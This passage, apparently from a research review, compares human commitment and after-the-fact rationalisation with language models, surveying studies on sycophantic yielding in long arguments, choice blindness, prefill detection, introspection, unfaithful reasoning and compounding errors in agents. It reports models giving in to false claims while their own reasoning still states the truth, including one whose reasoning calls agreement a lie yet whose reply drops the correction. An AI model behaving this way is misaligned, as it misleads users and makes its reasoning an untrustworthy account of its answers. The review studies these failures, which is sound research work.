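The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of cases in which even the model's first reply did not give the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every conversation, including its own, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

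These rates are high partly because the test gives a model many chances to fail. If a model had a 4% chance of giving in on each turn, it would collapse in about 64% of 25-turn conversations, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Terra. Few real users would argue for 25 turns. But if a model can give in on any turn and the conversation stops as soon as it does, a persistent user will usually win eventually without good evidence.

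All four models defended the truth better against stereotypes than against other false claims. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but do not train them to defend ordinary facts against a stubborn user. This fits the idea that whether a model yields depends on what its training rewarded, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

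The model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 20.0% of those that used faulty logical arguments. This does not prove that emotional appeals work better, because the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

A model can give in to a challenge without being persuaded. Tang and colleagues examined cases where a model gave in to a false claim and its reasoning was available. The correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports the same pattern in multiple-choice tests, where the reasoning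 of strong models often stayed correct while the final answer changed.

Tang and colleagues infer that these models choose to please the user. The evidence makes simple forgetting unlikely in most of the collapses, but a correct fact in a model's reasoning does not show what caused its reply. The cause still matters for escalation, because a model that drops its support for a failing project only to satisfy the user may support it again when the user changes their mind.

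### Arguments about moral questions

Wang and Koch argue that yielding and resisting are parts of one process, and that a single sycophancy score doesn't show when a model does each. They asked models to rate moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a different position. If that position was one or two points away, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance towards it. If it was at least four points away, they moved only 7% to 24%. Differences in the quality of the arguments, as rated by a separate model, explained little of this pattern.

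People also tend to accept views close to their own and reject distant ones. Someone could therefore move a model further with a series of modest arguments than with one bold one, although Wang and Koch did not test such a series. The pattern did not appear in a small check with 17 factual questions, so it may be specific to matters of opinion.

In another experiment, a model discussed each dilemma with three copies of itself, each instructed to support or oppose its view. The two less capable models lost confidence steadily as opposition grew. Five more capable models held their position as long as one copy supported them. When all three copies opposed them, they gave way in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the less capable models. Three of the five were most confident when one copy supported them and two opposed them, even more than when all three supported them. A single ally also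 helps people resist a majority.

Wang and Koch also tested whether models keep a planted answer after accepting it. They repeated the answer and added an argument for the model's original view. Seven of the eight models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen 2.5 did so in 86%. In those cases, the models kept positions they had not originally held, much as people in choice-blindness experiments accept choices they never made.

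This resembles human commitment, but the evidence from GPT-4o counts against self-justification as the cause. GPT-4o was far more likely to adopt a planted answer when the prompt called it the model's own, but no more likely to keep it. It kept about 24% of adopted answers whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, the user or another AI. If the model were defending its own past judgment, it should have kept the answers attributed to itself more often. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4o adopted few answers from another AI, and those may have been the ones it found most convincing, which would make it less likely to drop them.

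### How people respond to a challenge

A public challenge can make people more committed, as it did in Fox and Staw's experiment for administrators with insecure jobs, for whom backing down would have proved their critics right. An assistant has no career to protect, and its training may have taught it that users like it when it backs down.

The contrast between people and models is only partial. Sleesman and colleagues found little relation between resistance from others and escalation, and people in Asch's experiment often followed an obviously wrong majority. People can hold their position or give way, depending on who challenges them and what they stand to lose. Models also do both, but studies so far link their behaviour to where an answer appears, whether someone names an alternative, and how the models were trained.

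Nobody has yet directly compared how people and models respond when challenged. Researchers could give both the same failing project and the same critic, and vary whether the criticism is public or private. If people keep funding the project more often after public criticism than after private criticism, but models do not, concern for reputation would be a likely reason for the difference. The critic should be wrong in half of the cases, to distinguish models that recognise failure from those that abandon any project when someone objects.

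## Do explanations give reasons or justify what was already said?

An assistant that gives in to a user can usually explain its new answer as fluently as it explained the old one. The explanation may describe what led to the answer, or it may only justify what the assistant has already said. In the 1970s, psychologists were asking the same question about people.

### How people explain their choices

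In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported laying out four pairs of nylon stockings and asking 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer suggested it.

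In another of their experiments, students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86% of those who read it believed it had added to the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted much the same effect. The readers may therefore have explained their reaction as an outsider would, by asking what usually moves people. This resembles Bem's account of how people infer their own attitudes.

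*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a defence of introspection, argues that critics who rely on the stocking experiment confuse a decision with its causes. On this view, a shopper could correctly report that the last pair felt softest without knowing that it felt softest because it came last. This is a fair point, but no one could learn from such a report what would have changed the shopper's choice.

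Choice-blindness experiments provide a stricter test because the experimenter knows what the person really chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they mentioned in a later interview raised the total to no more than 26%. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different.

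Raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. In some explanations, participants praised a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, which cannot have been their original reason. Other explanations still fitted the original face, such as praising a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

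Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices too. The experiment doesn't show this, since a true explanation and an invented one can sound alike, but it does show that confidence and detail are poor signs that an explanation is true. It also suggests that people can invent reasons without the motive Staw called self-justification, because they have little to defend when they prefer one stranger's face to another's.

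### When an invented reason is useful

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that inventing reasons after acting can be useful. Instincts, habits and social norms often guide people well without giving them reasons. For example, a baby who crawls to a ledge may pull back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the baby then adopts that belief to make sense of pulling back, it gains a true belief that it can use elsewhere. Cushman calls this a useful fiction because the belief did not cause the action but improves later reasoning.

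The argument works only if the action contains useful information. Cushman describes someone who wants cookies and believes they are in the kitchen, but goes to the living room. If this person then decided that the cookies must be in the living room, they would still be in the wrong room and would now also have a false belief.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, object that even useful rationalising can make beliefs less accurate. In their earlier research, people judged that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than to work, although the child's circumstances were the same. They also argue that people may count the same influence twice. For example, someone who avoids a river path out of habit may decide that the river must be frightening. The habit remains, so the person now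 has both the habit and the fear, and may invent more fear to explain the stronger reluctance. Stanford and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of rationalising is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with.

Both arguments can also apply to language models. Working out a reason for a model's earlier answer could provide new information if careful reasoning produced the answer, but not if the answer was a random draw. In the second case, treating the reason as further support would repeat the mistake in the prize-and-frog game.

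### Telling models that they chose the other option

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people who compare AI replies to produce training data notice when someone swaps their choices. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

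| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the reply they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either reply in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

The clearest cases of invented reasons are the 42 explanations that fitted the swapped reply. One participant had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed a reply that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised its accuracy. But more of the explanations fitted the original reply than the swapped one. People often missed the swap and still remembered something of their real reason, so the 91% figure overstates how readily they adopted new ones.

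Wu also had 15 language models compare 200 pairs of replies and explain their choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told each model it had chosen the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. The models had an easier task than the people because their original choices and explanations were still in the transcript, whereas the people saw only the swapped reply.

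Wu argues that the models caught the false claim by matching text, not by monitoring themselves, because DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, when its first reply gave only its choice and no reasons. Wu's abstract presents this jump as if it were general, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models. Six models detected nearly every false claim with or without their reasons. Even DeepSeek-R1 may have kept track of its choice and simply followed the user's request to describe one reply's strengths.

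Open pressure was far more effective. The user named the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of cases. This median covers 13 models because a coding error affected the test for the other two. Because the user had just reminded the model what it chose, the switching shows sycophancy rather than choice blindness. Some of it may also have been reasonable, since these comparisons often had no clear right answer. Wu's human participants agreed with the existing labels for the same kind of data only 56.1% of the time.

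### Putting words in a model's mouth

The closest equivalent to the card trick is to change the transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted or edited text in the assistant's turn, then tested whether the model could tell. They used questions on which the model had a consistent preference, such as one for indie video games.

When prompted to check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of inserted answers that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms. People noticed swapped faces at roughly similar rates, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

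Models also often returned to their usual answer without reporting anything odd. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether they flagged the text as foreign, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they abandoned it. A model can therefore undo a planted choice without recognising that somebody planted it, because its parameters still favour the original answer.

A model that detects a planted answer does not necessarily remember its own answer. Wang and colleagues point out that it may instead judge the text to be out of character, as in "Gemini wouldn't say that". Someone who knew Gemini well could make the same judgment from a transcript.

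In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried a more direct check inside Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern associated with the word "bread" to the model's internal activity while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case, it recognised that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it. Adding the pattern after the planted word, when the user asked about that word, had no similar effect.

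Lindsey concludes that some models check a word against their earlier internal prediction of what they would say. This would differ from rereading the transcript, which doesn't contain the prediction. But the added pattern may also have made "bread" seem a natural response to the sentence, whoever gave it. Lindsey describes these abilities as unreliable and tested only one or a few wordings of each prompt.

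The random words in this experiment were also easier to disown than the plausible preferences that Wang and colleagues inserted, because an assistant is more likely to question an absurd word inserted into its turn than a sensible recommendation.

Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can often detect when researchers have added a concept to their internal activity, even if they cannot name the concept. They then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", giving a plausible answer when they do not have the real one, as the people holding the wrong photograph did.

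### A secret choice that never existed

A model can also explain a choice that it had not yet made when it claims to have made it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The software filled in that reply, so the transcript was identical in every run and the secret choice could not differ between runs. But when the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers ranged across all ten options.

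The models could hold on to a secret choice if they were given one. When the hidden instructions said it was option 8, the models later gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Other researchers had seen a model's answers change during a similar guessing game and inferred that its hidden belief was drifting. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the answers drifted when there was no secret choice, but almost never when there was one.

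Shkolnikov then let the software draw an option at random, using the model's probabilities, and added it to the transcript. The models' later answers matched that draw in about 99% of cases, and their explanations gave a reason for whichever option had come up. In another version, the instructions supplied both the choice, option 8, and a reason for it, that 8 was an even number. The models gave that reason when asked.

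Suppose two copies of a model start from the same transcript, and one samples option 3 while the other samples option 7. Each can explain its choice, but neither explanation can account for the difference, because the copies were identical until the sampling.

Choosing a number is an unusual case because there is rarely a good reason to prefer one, whereas an assistant's recommendations usually depend on facts in the conversation. Suppose a model recommends plan A with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.4, but would recommend B with probability only 0.1 if B were not cheaper. If it happens to recommend B and then cites the low price, it has named something that did make B more likely. But from the same starting point it would have recommended A in 60% of runs, and could have defended A just as well, so the price does not explain why this run produced B instead of A.

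The explanation alone also cannot show that price had any influence, because the model could have written it from the two plans and the recommendation, as anyone else reading the transcript could. To test this, a researcher would have to raise B's price, keep everything else the same and measure the probabilities again. If B's probability stayed at 0.4, the price was not a cause.

### Reasoning written before the answer

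The reasoning that many models write before they reply is more likely to be a cause of the answer than an explanation written afterwards, because it is in the context when the model produces the answer. Researchers shifted agents' choices by inserting a sentence that named a different action into the agents' reasoning, though the effect was smaller near the end.

But reasoning can help produce an answer and still leave out what mattered most. Shkolnikov cites a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations, meaning written reasoning that misrepresents why a model gave its answer. In one test, the right answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. This pattern made models more likely to choose A on the next question, but their reasoning gave other grounds for A and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

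Some of the reasoning may also be justification, even though all of it comes before the final answer. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, models reasoned about whether to admit that they had received a confidential tip before a share purchase. In about 87% of the reasoning passages, the model stated its answer before the end of the passage. The rest of the reasoning could then be a defence of that decision, and the final answer partly repeats it. Shkolnikov therefore also cut each passage just before the first sentence in which the model committed to an answer, and measured its preference there.

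A model's final answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. Tang and colleagues found that this often happened when models gave in to false claims during 25-turn arguments.

However, some of what models report about themselves is accurate. In 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option should count. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, so they cannot have inferred the weights from their behaviour in the way Bem proposed. Further training improved their reports. Lindsey counts this as evidence that models have some access to what drives their decisions.

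The result concerns a lasting tendency, not the cause of a single answer. A model might correctly report that it gives price a lot of weight and still be wrong about why it recommended plan B in a particular case. Lindsey also describes an earlier finding that the mechanism a model uses to judge whether it recognises a name seems separate from the ones that retrieve facts about it. A model's true statement about itself may therefore come from a process other than the one it describes.

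### What the transcript preserves

People and models are most alike in the explanations they give after a choice. Both can defend a choice they did not make, and the quality of the defence does not show that the choice was not theirs. Neither seems to need a reputation to protect, since people did this when the choice concerned strangers' faces and models did it when the choice concerned random numbers. Wounded pride may give a manager an additional reason to defend a failing project, but an assistant could produce the same defence without anything like pride.

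A person who misremembers a choice usually has no record to consult, while a model can read its earlier recommendation word for word. Most of the models in Wu's study used the transcript to correct a false claim that the user made calmly. But a model also depends on the record more than a person does. If someone edits the transcript, the model loses its main evidence of what it chose, although it may still prefer the same option. By contrast, people in the choice-blindness experiments sometimes described the option they had really chosen even while looking at the wrong one.

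An accurate transcript shows which plan the assistant recommended, but not how close it came to recommending another. A recommendation with a probability of 0.51 can read exactly like one with a probability of 0.99. This matters when a project starts to fail. A manager may remember having had doubts at the start, but an assistant that never wrote its doubts down has to work out again how doubtful the plan was, from a transcript that already contains its argument for the plan.

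## Do a model's mistakes build on themselves in long tasks?

A transcript contains a model's mistakes as well as its recommendations, and the model rereads those mistakes before each new step. Several experiments show that this makes further mistakes more likely. A model that keeps failing in the same way may only be continuing the pattern in its transcript, even if it looks as if it is refusing to give up.

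### Separating the causes of decline

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when mistakes have no influence on each other. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects itself, will complete 100 steps without a mistake in only 37% of runs. In general, as Sinha and colleagues show, a model with accuracy p on each step can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. This gives the model an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake at 99% accuracy, and 693 steps at 99.9%. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that mistakes build on themselves, and researchers have to look at the accuracy of individual steps.

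A model's accuracy can fall during a long task because it has more text to read, because later steps are harder, or because its own errors mislead it. To separate these causes, an experimenter can test the model at the same step each time and change only whether the earlier answers are correct. The length of the text and the difficulty of the step stay the same, so any difference in accuracy must come from the errors.

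### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. The prompt listed 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's value to a running total. If the total was 57 and "doubt" was worth −64, the right reply was −7. They scored each change in the total separately, so one mistake did not automatically make every later answer wrong.

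All but the two smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly when they had to do only one of the two, so most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of a running total.

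Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, which they attribute to the longer text. It fell further as the share of wrong totals increased. They call this effect of a model's earlier outputs on its later ones self-conditioning.

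Larger models were more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at predicting what is likely to come next, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is likely. This fits the idea that a model infers what sort of speaker produced the text it is continuing, in this case a careless one.

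A model's earlier answers can affect its later ones even when no mistake is involved. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn and found that it shifted the model's answer to a different question. In models without post-training and in small assistants, ten attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, accounted for the whole effect. In models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of the effect.

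### Reasoning helps if the model can ignore the errors

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to the earlier totals. The models could calculate the total without them, because the words the user had named were still in the transcript and their values could be added up again. Reinforcement learning may also have trained these models to work out the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of errors.

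Models can do worse on a problem after reading failed attempts at it, even when told to check them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. One task was the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Qwen3 32B solved 78% of these puzzles from scratch, 43% after reading one wrong solution and 25% after reading two. The strongest models' scores fell much less. On competition maths, GPT-5 lost at most about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro about four.

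The models' new solutions to the Game of 24 resembled the wrong ones in structure. If a wrong solution began by multiplying 8 by 7, the next attempt might begin with the same step and then do something different. The models lost accuracy even when they were told that the solution was wrong. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at cases where a model had correctly judged the solution to be wrong, Nvidia's Nemotron models did about as well as they had from scratch, but OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20B still did much worse.

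This result matters for escalation because it shows that a model can detect an error and still be influenced by it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise and correct planted mistakes, and also found that the models often repeated their own errors even after catching them. Models' attachment to their own work cannot be the general explanation, since most of the wrong solutions in Cheng and colleagues' experiment came from other models.

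A model's ability to solve a problem offers limited protection against earlier errors in the conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how well models' success on problems without errors in view predicted their success on the same problems with errors in view. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation was 0.30 after two wrong assistant turns and about zero after ten, although a correlation near zero would also occur if the model were failing nearly every problem.

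A single mistake often does no lasting damage. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) started with reasoning that had led to a correct answer, altered one step and had the model continue from there. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28% of cases. It explicitly corrected the error in 27%, and in the remaining 45% it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. These shares depend on how the replies are classified, and a simpler set of rules gave 43% instead of 28%.

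### Do hallucinations snowball?

Muru Zhang and colleagues introduced the term "hallucination snowballing" in 2023 for when a model makes a false claim early in a reply and then defends it, even though it could identify the claim as false when shown it separately. Chakrabarti tested whether one false claim makes the next more likely in long factual answers. Qwen3 models of different sizes wrote the answers, and a version of Claude searched the web for evidence supporting each claim.

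The table covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. This excludes topics a model knew nothing about, where one unsupported claim would follow another even if earlier mistakes had no effect on later ones.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
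| 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models were less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another. Their error rate after a supported claim fell proportionally even faster, so the ratio of the first rate to the second rose with model size. Chakrabarti concludes from this rising ratio that larger models snowball faster, but the gap between the two rates was about 20 percentage points in each of the three larger models. The smallest model was wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35.

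Chakrabarti's summary begins "Bigger language models are less reliable", which is misleading for the same reason. From the start of an answer to the end, the share of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72% in the smallest Qwen3 model and from 11% to about 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model declined more but was still far more accurate at the end. Some of this decline may also be unrelated to earlier errors, since a writer who states the best-known facts first leaves harder ones for later.

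To test for a cause, Chakrabarti had a larger model follow the smaller one's answer token by token. Where the larger model strongly favoured a token that the smaller one had underrated, software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities. This made the disagreement between the two models vary less across possible tokens while keeping its average the same. In six models from three families, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3 14B, it fell from about 22% to 9%.

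This is good evidence that how a model chooses its words affects how much it makes up, even when its general knowledge stays the same. It is weaker evidence that one false claim causes another:

- The software made 16 to 48 adjustments in a typical answer of about 256 tokens, so the smaller model received repeated guidance from a better one.
- Each Qwen3 and OLMo model was tested on only about 20 answers, and Chakrabarti reported the best of several settings after seeing the results.
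- All the models had their reasoning turned off, which Sinha and colleagues found makes models more vulnerable to their own errors.

In a second test, software intervened only between one unsupported claim and the next. Between 21% and 60% of the second claims were then supported. But Chakrabarti had selected these answers because their second claim was unsupported, so some would have improved on a new attempt even without the intervention. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervention produced a supported claim 33% to 39% of the time, while the table shows that, without it, a supported claim followed an unsupported one half the time. These figures come from different sets of answers, but they show why the test needed a comparison with random changes. A more direct test would replace the first false claim with a true one and let the model continue unaided.

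### What failed actions cost an agent

Agents are models that act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. When an action fails, the action and the resulting error message stay in the agent's context. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent completed 40% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions, but only 7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the record.

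Difficult tasks could explain much of that gap, because agents make more failed actions on them and complete them less often. Wang, An and colleagues therefore stopped the agent partway through a task and continued from the same point with different records. They added failed actions with error messages in some runs, and the same number of neutral turns with the same amount of text in others. The household and the number of actions left were identical. The table shows the change in the success rate, in percentage points, when they stopped the agent a quarter of the way through.

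| Added to the record | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed actions | −4.7 | −5.7 | −8.2 |
| Neutral turns of the same length | −0.9 | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Extra cost of the failures | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Failed actions did more harm than neutral text, but with three added turns, length alone accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. The extra loss from failures did not grow steadily with their number. Halfway through a task, it was 2.0 points for one failure, 3.0 for two and 2.9 for three. The experiment therefore shows that a record of failure is harmful, but not that each failure makes the next one more damaging.

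The extra loss was also small compared with the 32-point difference between ordinary runs with and without errors. Most of that difference probably came from the difficulty of the tasks or from whatever caused the agent's mistakes.

Deleting failures from the record had a larger effect. Removing two failures raised the success rate by 20 percentage points a quarter of the way through and by 14 points halfway through. But deletion also shortens the text, and Wang, An and colleagues did not test whether deleting neutral turns would help as much. These runs also differed from the others because only records that already contained two failures could be used.

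### Errors that return through memory

An agent that starts each task with an empty context cannot be misled by the previous transcript, but many agents save notes for later, and errors in those notes can mislead them. False statements in Gemini 2.5 Pro's goals and summaries misled it in this way while it played Pokémon. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error might survive even after someone deletes the note that contained it.

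Suppose an agent in an online shop saves the rule "always buy the cheapest result". It follows the rule on the next task and buys the wrong size. Someone then deletes the rule, but the purchase records remain. When the agent later looks through them for lessons, it finds several cases of buying the cheapest item and may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction.

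To limit it, they designed a memory system called Anti-Persistence. The agent keeps records of what it did and how each task ended. It can write advice for the current task from those records, but it discards the advice afterwards. They tested the system with three models on ALFWorld, an online shopping task and a set of simulated science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, the average success rates were:

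| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Records of past tasks, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and saved rules | 49.3% |
| Saved rules only | 49.0% |

In a closer comparison, the only difference was whether the agent kept or discarded its advice. On household tasks, discarding it raised success by 28 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 3 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Saved advice was clearly harmful in these experiments, but this does not show that errors were causing more errors, because correct advice can also do harm if it does not suit the next task or takes up space that a useful example could have filled.

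Two further results support that alternative. On the shopping task, adding only rules that a stronger model, GPT-5.5, had approved still lowered Anti-Persistence's success rate from 56% to 44%. In another test, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed about one task fewer with the wrong rules than with none, which suggests that an agent does not always follow bad advice.

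The most direct evidence that a model's errors lead to more of the same errors is only a correlation. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule as harmful if the success rate was at least five points lower on tasks that used it than on tasks that did not. In most of the six settings they examined, rules derived from work done under flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves. They acknowledge that this result does not establish a cause. An agent may use the same kinds of rule on difficult tasks, where success is lower anyway. Researchers could test for a cause by planting a wrong rule in half of an agent's runs, deleting it after a few tasks and counting how often the agent writes it again.

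### Repeating an error is not the same as escalating

Escalation means deciding to continue despite evidence of failure, so a series of mistakes does not count as escalation on its own. An agent can appear to escalate in three ways.

| What the agent does | What it knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats an error | It may have no evidence that anything is wrong | Adding up a total incorrectly after earlier wrong totals |
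| Fails to notice failure | The evidence is there, but it misreads or overlooks it | Reporting progress when its searches have found nothing useful |
| Continues after recognising failure | It has concluded that the approach is not working | Saying that a plan has failed, then spending more on it when a better plan is available |

Only the last of these is clearly escalation. People can also escalate because they misread the evidence, for example when a manager stays too optimistic about a project, but this is hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake in reasoning.

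In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, the models made repeated errors, but nobody told them that their totals were wrong, and they had no other course to choose. The models in Chakrabarti's experiment likewise received no evidence that their claims were false. In both cases one mistake may have led to another, but neither result can be called a decision to continue.

Real tasks mix these behaviours. Sinha and colleagues also searched other researchers' notes on failed agent runs for cases that resembled self-conditioning. They found such cases in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general research tasks), 33% on the shopping task and 48% in ALFWorld. But their search covered agents that misjudged their own progress, agents that noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause, and inefficient plans shaped by earlier errors, so these percentages do not measure how often agents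 escalated.

In *The Cost of Failure*, the error messages did give the agent evidence that its actions had failed. Wang, An and colleagues describe one run in which the agent kept attempting invalid actions after such a message. But their main experiment measured whether the agent finished the household task, not whether it repeated the failed action. Continuing with the task was the right decision, so the agent may have succeeded less often because it was distracted, not because it was stubborn.

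Cheng and colleagues came closest to showing that models persist after recognising failure, because some models rejected a solution and then produced a similar one. But these models were trying to write something new and had no project to invest in. The searches in Xiao and Yu's experiment are more like a failing course of action, because the agents could have changed direction. For Qwen3-Next, the neutral record alone reduced changes of strategy by 13 points, much less than the dead-end record did. However, this does not show that the agent had recognised the dead end.

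### Does the amount already spent matter?

None of these experiments separates the effect of having done the work from the effect of having a record of it to read. Xiao and Yu tested agents with up to ten dead-end steps, but an agent with ten has both done more work and read more examples of the same approach. If it changes direction less often, either could be the reason. Even a perfect correlation between time spent and persistence would not show that the agent persisted to avoid wasting its earlier work.

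Bose varied past spending on its own and found no effect, though the test could have missed a small one. Bose suggests that pride, regret and the dislike of losses may have no direct counterpart in this kind of text, but notes that the experiment cannot establish this. The model also had not done any of the work.

In a better test, researchers would let an agent choose between two ways of finding a fault in a program, then make its choice fail either two or ten times. For each number of failures, they would charge the agent either $1 or $100 in total. They would set the price at random and tell the agent so, because it might otherwise assume that a high price meant a good method. They would add neutral turns to make all the records the same length. Every agent would have the same amount of money left, and the method it had not chosen would have a better chance of success at the same future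 cost.

Before the agent decided whether to switch methods, the researchers would give its transcript to a separate run of the model and ask whether the chosen method was failing, because asking the agent itself might change its decision. If the separate run did not detect the failure, the agent could have persisted because it missed the failure too.

Suppose agents continued with a method in 40% of runs after two failures and 60% after ten, regardless of how much they had paid. The record of failed attempts would be affecting their decision, but the amount paid would not. If they instead continued in 45% of runs after paying $1 and 55% after paying $100, with the same number of failures, the amount paid would itself be affecting their decision. Their original preference for the method could not explain this difference, because the researchers would have set the price at random after the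 agents chose it.

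## What should we expect of assistants in long conversations?

Most experiments so far have given models a single decision, a puzzle or an automated task. In a long conversation, a person also reads each reply and can accept a mistake, correct it or argue for it. The mechanisms behind models' persistence lead to five predictions about such conversations, though the evidence for them is uneven.

### Guessing too early

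*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested what happens when a user explains a task one piece at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user then adds, over later messages, that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

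Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received tasks in pieces over several messages than when they received the same tasks in one message. Splitting the tasks had not lost much information, because the models scored almost as well with all the pieces in a single list as they did with the original tasks.

On programming and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 points out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the harm from guessing early. Conversations ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a correct first attempt could count as late just because it ended the conversation.

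A follow-up test with GPT-4o gives better evidence. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when the user listed every piece in a single message, but 76.6 when the same list came at the end of a conversation that had already revealed the pieces one by one. The final message contained the same facts both times, so something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

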